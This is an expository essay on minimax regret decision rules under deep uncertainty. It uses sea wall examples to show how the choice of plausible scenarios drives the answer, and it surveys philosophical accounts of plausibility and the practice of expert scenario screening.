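# Plausibility cutoffs in minimax regret analysis and whether they bring probability judgments back

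## Minimax regret and why the scenario set decides its answer

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between options when nobody can say how likely different futures are. For each option, the analyst calculates how far it falls short of the best available option in each future. The rule picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, list uses in flood defence, waste management, the siting of facilities and energy planning. British planners call the method least worst regret.

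Minimax regret uses no probabilities, which is its main attraction, but someone has to decide which futures to include. One far-fetched future can determine the answer, so analysts usually include only futures they regard as plausible. Critics object that judging a future plausible is itself a probability judgment.

People turn to such a rule under deep uncertainty. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an overview from the American policy research institute RAND, uses the term for cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, which probability distributions to use for it, or how to value the outcomes. The relevant case for minimax regret is the one where analysts can list possible futures but do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely they are. Anderson and Zachary give the example of home heating in Britain, where households may move to hydrogen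 or to electric heat pumps, depending on government action, technology and public attitudes. They see no reasonable way to put probabilities on the possible mixes in 2040.

Each scenario on the analyst's list describes one way the future could go, in enough detail to determine how well each option would do.

### The rule, worked on a sea wall

Suppose a coastal town must build either a low sea wall or a high one. The low wall costs 30 (millions, say), or 150 if a deluge comes and floods the streets behind it. The high wall costs 70 either way. The regret of an option in a scenario is its extra cost compared with the best option available in that scenario. In symbols, with C(x, s) for the cost of option x in scenario s,

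R(x, s) = C(x, s) − the smallest C(z, s) over all available options z,

and minimax regret picks the x whose largest R(x, s), over all the scenarios s in the set, is smallest.

| | Cost, no deluge | Cost, deluge | Regret, no deluge | Regret, deluge | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 30 | 150 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| High wall | 70 | 70 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

If no deluge comes, the town that built the high wall has wasted 40. If one does come, the town that built the low wall pays 80 more than it needed to. The largest regret is 40 for the high wall and 80 for the low wall, so the rule selects the high wall.

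If we remove the deluge from the list, only the dry future remains. The low wall then has no regret and the high wall has a regret of 40, so the town chooses the low wall under the rule. The walls and their prices are the same as before, and the town's choice changes only because the list of scenarios did.

The American statistician Leonard Savage published the rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), a review of a book by Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory. Wald's own rule minimised the worst outcome as it stood. Savage first subtracted whatever result was the best attainable in each state of the world. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, a history of the episode, quotes Savage's verdict on the unsubtracted version: "no serious justification for it has ever been suggested". Savage did not much like the word "regret", though. Savage (1972), in *The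 Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first came out in 1954, calls the quantity "loss" and complains that "regret" is charged with emotion. (Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, dates the method to the early 1980s, when several authors wrote about regret in decision making, but the formula in Savage's review is the one planners use now.)

A planner who instead minimises expected cost needs a probability p for the deluge. The low wall then costs 30 + 120p on average and the high wall costs 70, so the low wall is cheaper when p is below one third. Equal weighting sets p to one half, which raises the low wall's expected cost to 90 and makes the high wall the better choice. Wald's rule, which minimises the worst cost, also selects the high wall, because its worst cost is 70 and the low wall's is 150.

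On this table, minimax regret agrees with two of its rivals, and with the third for any p above one third. It differs from Wald's rule if we replace the deluge with a surge that pours over either wall and costs the town 400 behind the low one and 395 behind the high one. Wald's rule picks the high wall, which saves 5 in the surge but costs 40 more in the dry future. Minimax regret picks the low wall, because the regrets in the surge are only 5 for the low wall and 0 for the high one. Anderson and Zachary regard this as the main argument for working with regret, because a scenario affects the decision only if the choice makes a difference in it.

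Savage's second argument was that minimising maximum regret can let a person use evidence that a worst-case rule would make him ignore. Suppose a man has a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new one lowers his utility by 1. Using the old one raises it by 1 if the ladder is sound and lowers it by 10 if it is defective. If he maximises his minimum expected utility, he must discard the ladder whatever a test shows, because any chance of climbing it if it is defective would lower his expected utility by more than 1. His regret is 9 if he climbs a defective ladder and 2 if he discards a sound one. If he follows a test that is right 95 per cent of the time, his expected regret is 0.45 when the ladder is defective and 0.10 when it is sound, both far below the maximum regret of 2 from always buying a new one. A man who minimises his maximum regret will therefore use the test.

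There is also modest evidence from simulation. Anderson and Zachary drew random costs between 0 and 1 for three options in two equally likely scenarios. Minimising the worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret gave 0.329. A planner who knew the scenarios were equally likely and minimised the average cost would have reached 0.325. Minimax regret does well here, but two equally likely scenarios are close to the easiest test for a rule that ignores likelihood.

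A drawback of regret is that it depends on which options are available. Suppose the town could also leave the shore open and lease it to a port, which would earn it 20 in the dry future and cost it 400 in a deluge. In the dry future the best result is now a gain of 20, so the regrets of the low and high walls rise to 50 and 90. In the deluge they stay at 80 and 0. The largest regrets are 80 for the low wall, 90 for the high wall and 330 for the lease. The rule now picks the low wall because of an option that nobody would choose. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms bidding for public projects could exploit this by submitting dummy proposals. Planners can at least see and screen the options, but futures are harder to screen because there is nothing to check them against.

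### Why public planners want a rule without probabilities

Minimax regret appeals partly because it is cautious. Someone who answers for a flood or a blackout pays more attention to the worst outcome than to the average one. The stronger reason is that public investment decisions make and lose money for particular firms, so officials need, as Anderson and Zachary point out, a clear-cut procedure that leaves no room for suspicions of bias or favouritism. If an official writes down a probability, people are likely to ask where it came from.

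Zachary adds a reason specific to government. Some futures depend on political decisions that ministers have not yet made, and it would be improper for a public body to second-guess those decisions by publishing odds. He is not convinced that this justifies ignoring likelihood altogether. He writes that anyone who thinks highly likely scenarios should count for more than highly unlikely ones might regard a probability-free rule as suboptimal, and that such a rule often stays in use for pragmatic reasons.

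Savage defended minimax regret differently, as a rule for groups. He thought that a single person always has some probabilities, however vague, and so does not strictly need the rule, but that a group may have no shared ones. Each member uses their own probabilities to work out how much they would expect to lose if the group adopted a given option instead of the one they think best. The group then chooses the option whose largest personal loss is smallest. In Savage's phrase, which Giocoli quotes, this keeps down "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion". The arithmetic is the same as when the rule is applied to a list of possible futures, but here the list is of people's opinions.

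When a group uses minimax regret, one member with a bizarre opinion can sway the whole group's decision, because the rule ignores how many people hold each view. Savage called it "flagrantly undemocratic" for that reason. He expected users of the rule to admit a wide class of reasonable opinions and exclude those that colleagues would agree were utterly absurd, but in the 1951 review he conceded that defining "reasonable" was a real difficulty of the theory. Some restriction on the list of opinions was thus part of the method almost from the start. By the 1972 edition Savage had given up on the larger project, and its preface lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the older statistics.

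### A few extreme scenarios fix the answer

A long and varied list of scenarios does not dilute the influence of any single entry. Suppose we add to the two sea wall scenarios a stormy future in which the low wall costs 60 and the high wall 70. The regrets there are 0 and 10, so the largest regrets remain 80 for the low wall and 40 for the high wall. Adding a hundred such storms would not change the answer. Each option's largest regret comes from a single scenario, so with two options, at most two scenarios determine the result.

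Anderson and Zachary prove something much more general. Suppose the decision consists of n quantities that can vary continuously, such as the heights of n stretches of wall. Suppose too that the costs are convex, meaning roughly that each scenario's cost curve is bowl-shaped, and that the rule has a single best answer. Then there is a group of at most n + 1 scenarios that gives the same answer on its own as the full list does. With one quantity to choose, two scenarios settle it, even if the analysts wrote fifty. (The theorem needs slightly less than convexity, but convex costs are the usual case.)

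Zachary gives the full proof for one variable, which takes only a few steps. Suppose x is the height of a wall and each scenario's regret is drawn as a curve over x. Each curve is bowl-shaped and touches zero at the wall height best suited to its scenario. The topmost curve at each wall height shows the largest regret there, so the topmost parts of the curves form an upper boundary. Minimax regret picks the wall height h at the lowest point of that boundary.

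Some scenario, K, has its curve on the boundary at h. Suppose K's curve is rising there, so that a slightly lower wall would reduce K's regret. Lowering the wall cannot reduce the largest regret, because h is the lowest point on the boundary, so some other scenario, L, must have the same regret as K at h and a curve that rises as the wall gets lower. Because the curves are bowls, K's regret keeps rising as the wall is raised above h, and L's keeps rising as it is lowered below h. An analyst who listed only K and L would therefore also choose h.

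If K's curve is falling at h, the same argument applies with the directions reversed. If the curve is at its minimum there, the largest regret is zero, so h is optimal in every scenario and there was no dilemma.

The analyst can revise or delete any other scenario without changing the answer, as long as that scenario's regret at h stays no higher than that of K and L. With n variables, "higher" and "lower" become directions in n-dimensional space. For every direction away from the best point, some scenario must keep the maximum regret from falling. By Carathéodory's theorem, a classical result about convex sets, n + 1 scenarios are enough to do this for all directions.

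The theorem fails when the choices are all-or-nothing, and more scenarios can then affect the answer. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with five scenarios and three projects, X, Y and Z, each of which the planner can accept or reject, where removing any one scenario changes the answer. With all five scenarios, minimax regret rejects every project. It accepts X and Y if the first scenario is removed, all three projects if the second is removed, X and Z if the third is removed, Y alone if the fourth is removed, and Z alone if the fifth is removed.

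Analysts tend to have thought least about the most extreme scenarios. They often add these scenarios as variants on the main storylines, to test how much the result can change, and the variants then end up determining the result. Two minor variants out of 19 scenarios did this in a British electricity plan for the winter of 2019–20. Anderson and Zachary conclude that in many applications the planner avoids arbitrary probabilities but faces "a similarly arbitrary choice of a very small number of specific scenarios".

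### How far the answer moves

Zachary works out a case in which one can measure the effect exactly. Let x be the amount of protection to buy, whether metres of wall or megawatts of spare generating capacity. In each scenario the total cost is

b·exp(−λx) + cx.

The first term is the expected damage, which is b with no protection and falls exponentially at rate λ as protection increases. The second is the cost of protection, at c per unit. The scenarios differ only in b, so a high b means a dangerous future.

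If the planner knew b, the best amount would be (1/λ)·ln(bλ/c). Subtracting the cost at that amount gives the regret of any x:

b·exp(−λx) + cx − (c/λ)·(1 + ln(bλ/c)).

For a fixed x this expression is itself convex in b, so it is always largest at one end of the range. Only the lowest and highest values of b can matter. Write b₁ for the lowest and b₂ for the highest. The minimax regret answer is the x at which their two regrets are equal, and solving for it gives

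x = (1/λ)·ln[ λ(b₂ − b₁) / (c(ln b₂ − ln b₁)) ].

Only the scenarios with the lowest and highest b appear in the formula. If the lowest b is 1 and the highest is 100, the fraction (b₂ − b₁)/(ln b₂ − ln b₁) is 99/4.605, or about 21.5. If the highest b is cut to 10 because nothing worse is considered plausible, the fraction becomes 9/2.303, or about 3.9. The first fraction is exactly 5.5 times the second, so the recommended protection falls by ln(5.5)/λ, or about 1.70/λ. Suppose each extra metre of wall divides the expected damage by 2.72 (that is, λ is 1 per metre) and c is also 1. The cutoff then lowers the recommended wall from 3.07 metres to 1.36, a reduction of more than half.

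The answer is more sensitive to the highest b than to the lowest. If the highest b stays at 100 and the lowest rises tenfold, from 1 to 10, the answer rises by only 0.60, from 3.07 to 3.67. A tenfold disagreement about the worst credible future changes the size of the wall by nearly three times as much as a tenfold disagreement about the mildest.

A planner who minimised expected cost would have less need to worry about whether to include the scenarios with the highest b. In this model, her answer depends only on the probability-weighted average of b. Suppose the other scenarios average 5. If she adds the one with b at 100 and gives it a probability of one in a thousand, the average rises to about 5.1 and the wall grows by about two centimetres. She can therefore keep an unlikely scenario on the list and give it little weight, whereas minimax regret has no such weights and requires her to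 either count it in full or leave it out.

### What happens when nobody sets a limit

Zachary's model shows what happens if we try to avoid the argument by keeping every scenario. With λ and c at 1 and the lowest b at 1, his formula gives the following.

| Highest b on the list | Protection that minimax regret picks | Largest regret at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.36 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.07 | 2.11 |
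| 10,000 | 6.99 | 5.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.19 | 10.19 |

The growth is slow because exponential protection is very effective, but it has no limit. If the list has no highest b, every wall has unlimited worst-case regret, because for any wall there is a future bad enough that its builders would wish they had built a much higher one. All the options then tie at infinity, and the rule cannot rank them.

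This kind of breakdown can occur even when losses are bounded. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) studies the use of sample data to choose between two treatments, judged by a quantile of the outcome, such as the median, with all outcomes strictly between 0 and 1. If the analyst doesn't restrict the probability distributions that might have produced the data, then in some of the paper's cases every decision rule has a worst-case regret of 1, the most that anyone could lose. Every rule is therefore optimal by the minimax regret standard, including one that ignores the data.

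If the list of scenarios is finite but there is no standard for what may go on it, whoever writes the list can get the answer they want. Adding the deluge switched the result to the high wall. A resident who prefers the low wall can propose a future in which the high wall traps river water behind it and the town ends up paying 200, against 30 with the low wall. The high wall's largest regret is now 170 and the low wall's is still 80, so the result switches back to the low wall. Someone who prefers the high wall can then propose a bigger deluge. The only objection to either scenario is that it is hard to believe, and the rule doesn't take plausibility into account, so it can't exclude them.

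In the early 1950s, Savage illustrated the problem with an imagined offer of an even-money bet that the internal combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. His version of the rule allows a decision maker to randomise, and because the possible regrets on the two sides are equal, it amounts to tossing a fair coin to decide whether to take the bet. Nobody would do that, because betting against obsolescence was plainly a sound investment. Savage therefore defended the rule only for certain situations, chiefly those in which the greatest loss it allows is small compared with what the rival options could lose in states that do not seem "nearly incredible". This qualification excludes some states because they are too hard to believe, but he gave no test for applying it.

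An alternative to a sharp cutoff is to give each state a degree of membership in the list. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), the analyst multiplies the regrets in each state by that degree before looking for the largest. If the dry future has full membership and the deluge has membership m, the low wall's largest regret is 80m against 40 for the high wall, so the town builds low once m drops below one half. A "residual" state stands for whatever the analyst failed to list. The analyst has to assume bounds on how much better or worse one option could do than another in that state. If the upper bound is large enough, the residual state alone determines the choice, so the analyst still has to limit far-fetched possibilities by choosing a number.

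Nearly everyone who uses minimax regret adopts a plausibility cutoff, which is any rule that decides which scenarios or probability distributions an analysis may consider. Such cutoffs take three main forms. Under expert screening, the analyst asks specialists which scenarios are credible enough to include. With a credal set, the analyst uses all the probability distributions that he or she is unwilling to rule out, instead of a single one. An entropy neighbourhood contains every distribution whose relative entropy from a reference model is below a chosen radius. The reference model is the analyst's best single probability model, and relative entropy measures how far one distribution departs from another.

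## Possible, plausible, credible and probable

Every plausibility cutoff depends on someone's judgment of which futures to take seriously, and people who call a future plausible can mean at least five different things. The list below gives each of the five meanings, with an example of a flood that would not be plausible in that sense.

| Sense | A scenario passes if | A flood that fails |
|---|---|---|
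| Logical possibility | its description contains no contradiction | The water pours over the high wall but stays below the top of the low one |
| Consistency with accepted science | nothing in it conflicts with what scientists now accept | The water in the bay doubles overnight although none flows in |
| Known causal pathway | someone can say how it would come about, using only steps of a kind known to occur | The sea rises through a process that nobody has ever described |
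| Believability to an audience | the people who must act on it accept that it could happen | An undersea landslide sends a wave at a town that has never heard of such a thing |
| Likely enough to matter | its probability is high enough, given the costs, to affect the choice | A deluge with a chance of one in ten million |

A flood with a known pathway is also consistent with accepted science, and so logically possible. Believability doesn't fit into that order. Residents may dismiss the landslide wave, which geologists can explain, and believe in a flood that physics rules out. "Credible" usually means believable, but analysts use it loosely. Britain's National Grid, for instance, recommended least worst regret provided the cases cover "a range of credible outcomes" (from a National Grid report quoted in *The Scenario Culture*, Wheatcroft, Wynn and colleagues, 2019).

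Whether a flood is likely enough to matter depends on the costs as well as its probability. In the sea wall example, a planner who minimises expected cost switches to the high wall when the chance of a deluge reaches one third. A deluge with a 20 per cent chance falls short of that threshold, although it passes the other four tests. Probability also depends on how detailed the description is. A surge that peaks at 3.12 metres at ten past four on a Tuesday has a known cause and is easy to believe, but it has almost no chance of happening. Wheatcroft and colleagues similarly say that the price of electricity is very unlikely to follow any of the paths in analysts' energy scenarios, and that a probability for a single path is therefore arguably meaningless.

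### Levi's serious possibility

Several philosophers and economists have tried to give plausibility its own rules, separate from those of probability. Isaac Levi (2007), in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, counts a claim as a serious possibility for a person if and only if her full beliefs, meaning everything she currently treats as settled, do not entail that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on imprecise probability gives the example of someone who draws marbles from an urn to estimate the mix of colours. She takes for granted that she sees the colours correctly and leaves the possibility of misperceiving them out of her calculations.

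Serious possibility has no degrees. "A or B" is a serious possibility exactly when at least one of A and B is. A person then uses probabilities to compare the serious possibilities, but full beliefs alone do not determine those probabilities. Levi adds a separate rule, called a confirmational commitment, that specifies which probability distributions are permissible given a person's full beliefs. Two planners can therefore agree about which floods are seriously possible and disagree about how likely each one is.

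On Levi's account, an outcome can have zero probability and still be a serious possibility. If the height of a surge can vary continuously, any exact height has a probability of zero, but nothing the town believes rules that height out.

Levi also allows a decision maker to ignore some serious possibilities. He describes a bet on A that lapses if E turns out false, so that betting and not betting then pay the same. The falsity of E is a serious possibility but not a relevant one. Such scenarios don't affect a minimax regret choice, so they don't need to be screened out.

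Full beliefs can change. For example, a town may rule out a landslide wave until a survey finds loose sediment offshore. Under Levi's account, the town can leave the wave out of its analysis until then, even though nobody has proved that it can't happen.

### Surprise, possibility and rank

The English economist G. L. S. Shackle wanted a graded scale that owed nothing to probability. His question, as Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, reports it, is how surprised you would be if an outcome occurred while you still saw the world as you see it today. Zero surprise means that the outcome seems perfectly possible, and the maximum means that it seems impossible. Spohn (2017), in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, restates the theory with y(A) for the surprise of A on a scale from 0 to 1. Something that is bound to happen has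 a surprise of 0, a contradiction has a surprise of 1, and

y(A or B) = the smaller of y(A) and y(B).

Suppose a planner assigns a surprise of 0.3 to a deluge caused by a storm and 0.8 to one caused by a landslide. Her surprise at a deluge from either cause is 0.3, because the storm alone would be enough to cause one. If the two causes are mutually exclusive, their probabilities add instead, so probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02 give a probability of 0.12 for a deluge from either cause.

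The rule lets a person be equally unsurprised by a claim and by its opposite. A planner who knows nothing about deluges can assign zero surprise both to a deluge and to no deluge, whereas the two probabilities would have to sum to one. Shackle also liked that his scale can accommodate new outcomes. As Derbyshire explains, if three outcomes share all the probability and someone thinks of a fourth, at least one of the three must lose some, but surprise at the first three can stay the same. A defender of probability can answer that the planner should have kept some in reserve for "something else". Shackle thought that such a catch-all merely admits that the list is incomplete, and that the planner must still revise her numbers when a new outcome emerges from it. Shackle's reply is not very strong, since the new outcome can take its share from the reserve and leave the rest alone, though it is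 harder to decide how big the reserve should be.

Shackle's scale is too coarse for some purposes. In a lottery with a thousand tickets, one of which must win, the surprise of "some ticket wins" is zero. By the rule, at least one ticket must then have zero surprise, and since the tickets are all alike, they all do. A ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance therefore gets the same surprise value as heads in a coin toss. Levi thought that Shackle had overstated the conflict between surprise and probability. *Dissonance and Consistency according to Shackle and Shafer* (Levi 1981) treats them as complementary measures with different uses in an inquiry.

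Possibility theory, which Didier Dubois and Henri Prade set out in a book in 1988, has the same structure with the scale reversed. The possibility of a claim is one minus its surprise, and the possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two possibilities. Each claim also has a degree of necessity, which is one minus the possibility of its opposite. A deluge can have possibility 1 and necessity 0, meaning that nothing counts for or against it, which no single probability expresses. Spohn objects that Dubois and Prade leave it unclear what the numbers measure. The mathematics is consistent with interpreting possibility as an upper limit on an unknown probability, but an analyst who adopts that interpretation has brought probability back in.

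Spohn's own ranking theory grades disbelief in whole numbers. Rank 0 means that a person does not disbelieve a claim at all, higher ranks mean firmer disbelief, and contradictions have infinite rank. The rank of "A or B" is again the smaller of the two. For "A and B", where Shackle tried several rules and never settled on one, Spohn has

rank(A and B) = rank(A) + rank(B, supposing A).

If the town disbelieves to degree 1 that a deluge will come and, given a deluge, would disbelieve to degree 2 that the pumps will fail, then it disbelieves to degree 3 that both will happen.

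A person believes a claim if its opposite has a rank above zero, or above some higher threshold that she chooses. If she believes each of ten claims, she therefore believes all ten together, as firmly as the one she believes least. But ten independent claims with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 0.35. This difference matters for cutoffs, because under ranking theory a planner who disbelieves in each of a hundred floods must also disbelieve that any of them will occur. If at most one of the floods can occur and each has a probability of half a per cent, the chance that one occurs is 50 per cent, so it would be a serious mistake to disbelieve each flood merely because its probability was low. Spohn warns against treating ranks as a kind of logarithm of probability, and admits that he doesn't know how the two are related.

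### Possibilities that nobody has refuted

In *What's the Worst Case?* (2010), the philosopher Gregor Betz takes up the more practical question of what forecasters may assert when they have no probabilities. On his account, a future is possible if it is consistent with our background knowledge. Consistency is often hard to check, so at any time forecasters will have shown that some scenarios are consistent with what they know and that others are not, and many will remain undecided. Betz prefers to invent scenarios freely, try to refute them, and keep all those that survive, whereas a cautious forecaster might report only the scenarios shown to be possible.

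If forecasters show that A is possible, they have also shown that "A or B" is possible, whatever B is. But if they know only that A and B are each possible, they can't tell whether both could happen together. They sometimes can if they know the probabilities. If A and B each have a probability of 0.6, the probability that both happen is at least 0.2, because otherwise the probability of "A or B" would exceed one.

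Betz's policy is a sensible way to avoid overlooking a disaster, but it is dangerous for minimax regret because the scenarios that nobody has refuted include very extreme ones.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls a danger a mere possibility if the only argument for it is that nobody can rule it out. He would remove many such dangers from consideration. They are easy to invent on both sides of any question, so he asks whether the opposite effect, or a similar effect from the alternative action, has just as much support. If it does, the danger gives no reason to choose either way.

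This test helps when one resident imagines river water trapped behind the high wall and another responds by imagining an even bigger flood. The town can drop both scenarios if neither resident has any evidence, but it keeps the first if a hydrologist has measured the river and found that it would back up behind a high wall.

Hansson's test applies to each danger separately, so a hundred mere possibilities do not add up to one real danger, as a hundred small probabilities might. Hansson also sets a mere possibility aside however terrible it would be, whereas in an expected-cost calculation a large enough loss can make up for a tiny probability.

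### How scenario planners and UNESCO use the word

Scenario planners define plausibility less exactly. Wheatcroft and colleagues endorse a list of conditions requiring a scenario to be plausible, distinctive, consistent, relevant and challenging. To be plausible, it must come with a narrative that justifies each event or change in assumptions. This is close to requiring a known causal pathway, but an audience can accept a narrative that lacks one. Consistency, a separate condition, means that the analyst has considered how the main factors affect each other.

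Planners disagree about how plausibility relates to probability. Derbyshire describes a long dispute in which one side treats the possible as part of the probable and the other treats the probable as part of the possible. The oil company Shell, which made scenario planning famous in the 1970s, refused to attach probabilities to its scenarios because participants stopped examining damaging but unlikely-looking futures once they saw probabilities. National Grid took a similar position in 2014, when one of its managers called its scenarios "equally plausible". Wheatcroft and colleagues remark that this could be taken to mean that no scenario is more likely than another. Yet they also suggest that planners might rank scenarios by plausibility as a simple way to show relative likelihood, which uses plausibility to express probability.

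In 2005, UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science, known as COMEST, published a statement of the precautionary principle that calls for action against morally unacceptable harm that is "scientifically plausible but uncertain". The New World Encyclopedia's *Precautionary principle* reproduces it. According to the summary in the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, the principle does not cover hypothetical effects or imaginary risks, and a scientific examination must support the concern. It also does not cover risks that analysts can quantify, because ordinary risk management can deal with them.

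Scientific plausibility in this sense therefore requires more than consistency with science but less than a probability estimate. It is unclear how much more than consistency it requires. The OECD reports that critics make a similar complaint about the European Commission's 2000 guidance, which they say never specified the minimum scientific information that should trigger precaution.

### A detailed story that beats its own outline

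The narrative that planners demand can make a scenario seem more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 245 students in Canada to estimate the probability of events in the coming year. One group considered a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other considered an earthquake in California that would cause a flood drowning more than 1,000 people. Every flood that fits the second description also fits the first, so the second can't be more probable. Yet the average estimates (geometric means) were 2.2 per cent for the flood and 3.1 per cent for the flood caused by an earthquake.

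Professionals did no better when Tversky and Kahneman put a similar question to 115 analysts at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group gave a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union an average probability of 0.14 per cent. Another group gave a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break 0.47 per cent, more than three times as much.

In the best-known experiment every participant saw both descriptions, whereas nobody in these two studies did. After reading about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, 142 students chose whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85 per cent chose the second.

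Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in *The "Conjunction Fallacy" Revisited* (1999) that many people take "probable" in the Linda question to mean something like plausible or believable. That may well mean the students made no mistake about probability, but their answers still break the rules for plausibility in all of the formal senses. A flood happens either with an earthquake or without one, so under Shackle's rule its surprise is the smaller of the surprises of those two cases and can't exceed that of a flood with an earthquake. Possibility and ranking theory give the same result. Spohn describes a more general family of measures, which need not use numbers, and under these too, a claim can't be more plausible than something it entails. Of the five senses, only believability to an audience allows a more detailed story to be the more plausible one.

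An analyst who asks experts for plausible scenarios and judges them by how well the stories hang together will tend to favour detail. This is often harmless, because a deluge costs the town the same whether or not the scenario includes an earthquake. But when no good story explains a flood, the analyst may drop "a deluge from any cause" and keep "a deluge after an earthquake", although the first is at least as likely. Asking about frequencies helps. In a question about a health survey, Tversky and Kahneman found that 65 per cent of people judged the more detailed description more likely when asked what percentage of men fitted each one, but 25 per cent did when asked how many of 100 men fitted each.

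### A harm with no known mechanism

Now suppose a resident says that living behind a high wall will make people ill in a way nobody yet understands, and nobody can prove her wrong. She puts the cost as high as that of the trapped river water, which was enough to switch the town's choice to the low wall.

Her scenario is consistent with itself and with accepted science, but it has no known pathway, so it doesn't meet the planners' demand for a narrative. Betz would keep it until someone refuted it, while a forecaster who reports only demonstrated possibilities would leave it out. For Levi, the illness is not a serious possibility for the townspeople if they fully believe that walls are harmless, whether or not they could prove it. Shackle's scale gives no firm answer, since a person might say that nothing she knows rules out the illness and also that it would astonish her. If nothing supports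 this illness more than an equally mysterious one caused by the low wall, Hansson would set it aside, and the COMEST definition would exclude it as imaginary.

Hansson's question seems better than a demand for a mechanism. In 1847 the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis made staff at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The death rate among mothers fell from about 18 per cent in April to about 2 per cent in June. Doctors had no germ theory to explain the result, so a committee that insisted on a known mechanism could have dismissed the danger from unwashed hands, while one that asked for specific evidence would have had to take it seriously.

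But specific evidence exists only where someone has looked for it. If no one has compared the health of people behind high and low walls, that is part of the reason the resident's illness remains a mere possibility.

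## Expert screening of scenarios and its record

Planners who doubt their own judgment of what is plausible often ask a panel of specialists to cut a long list of futures to a short one. Wheatcroft and colleagues give two reasons for using outsiders. Planners left to themselves tend to write scenarios they already know they can handle, and specialists can often think of a wider range. The final list is usually very short because the common advice is to use no more than three to five scenarios.

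### From a long list to a short one

Suppose the town appoints eleven specialists to decide which floods to plan for. They first choose the factors that drive flooding, such as sea level and storm strength, and give a lowest and a highest credible value for each. Setting these limits requires a judgment of likelihood, because nobody can name a highest credible storm strength without some idea of how sure they must be that no storm will exceed it. Some organisers tell the experts how sure to be. In the US National Assessment, a study of climate impacts that began in 1997, the organisers asked each team to pick the two social or economic factors that mattered most, give each a range with "roughly 90 percent confidence", and combine the high and low values into scenarios. *Global-Change Scenarios* (CCSP, 2006), a draft review for the US Climate Change Science Program, reports that no team used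 this template.

Ranges that are right for each factor separately can be too narrow in combination. If two independent factors each have a 90 per cent chance of staying within their ranges, the chance that both do is 81 per cent. With five factors it is 59 per cent, so a panel that judged each factor correctly would still leave out the actual future about two times in five.

The specialists next combine the values and discard combinations whose values contradict each other. For this reason, the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, told users of its 2000 scenarios not to combine the population figures of one scenario with the economic path of another. A panel brings in likelihood when it treats an unusual combination as a contradictory one. For example, a weak storm might cause a record flood if it arrives on the highest tide of the year, so a panel that deletes this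 pair as inconsistent has judged it improbable.

The panel then rates the remaining scenarios. Many panels use the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Wheatcroft and colleagues mention a Delphi study that combined the views of 30 chief executives to build scenarios for the logistics industry up to 2025. If the question is "how plausible is this, from 1 to 5?", each member has to decide what the scale measures, and some will use it to rate probability.

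The choice of wall depends on the voting rule as well as the ratings. Suppose the town keeps any flood with a median rating of at least 3. If five specialists give the deluge a 5 and six give it a 2, the median is 2, so the deluge is excluded and the town builds the low wall under minimax regret. If one of the six had given it a 3, the median would have been 3 and the town would have built the high wall. The panel could instead keep every flood with at least one supporter, but then a single eccentric member could decide which wall the town builds, which is what Savage disliked about using minimax regret for groups.

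Finally, the panel drops any scenario that falls below its plausibility cutoff. Most panels give no number for the cutoff, but a few state it as a probability. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study of severe reactor accidents used a cutoff of one in a million per reactor per year for most kinds of accident.

Assessments also drop scenarios for reasons unrelated to likelihood. The National Assessment chose its climate projections in mid-1998 using nine criteria, including a fine enough grid, a daily cycle of sunlight and completion in time for quality checks. Only two models met most of the criteria, and each had runs for only one emissions scenario, a mid-range one. The two models projected global warming of 2.6°C and 4.2°C by 2100. None of the criteria concerned how likely those figures were. Omitting an extreme scenario has the same effect on a minimax regret analysis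 whether its computer run was late or a panel judged it implausible.

### The IPCC declines to give probabilities

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) is the best-known case of screening without probabilities. Its team reviewed the published scenarios, wrote four storylines about population, economic growth and technology, and used six computer models to turn them into 40 paths for greenhouse gas emissions. The team named no best guess and assigned no probabilities, but it left out "outlying 'surprise' or 'disaster' scenarios". A scenario is outlying if it is far from other published work, which isn't quite the same as being improbable. But in another passage, the IPCC warned that events most researchers consider rare might still occur and lead to outcomes fundamentally different from its model runs.

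The American climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001. The IPCC (2007) later summarised his side of the dispute as holding that experts should weight the scenarios, because decision-makers will otherwise inevitably do it themselves, without the established techniques for controlling well-known biases. Some researchers were already weighting the scenarios themselves. In July 2001 two climate modellers who wanted a probability distribution for future warming, and had no weights from the IPCC, treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely.

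Equal weights look neutral, but they depend on how the panel happened to divide up the future. With only the dry future and the deluge on the list, equal weights favoured the high wall. Suppose the panel had split the dry future into three versions that differ only in how busy the harbour is. The deluge would then get a weight of one quarter, the low wall's expected cost would fall to 60, against 70 for the high wall, and the planner would build low. (Minimax regret is immune to this, since duplicates of a scenario don't change the largest regret.)

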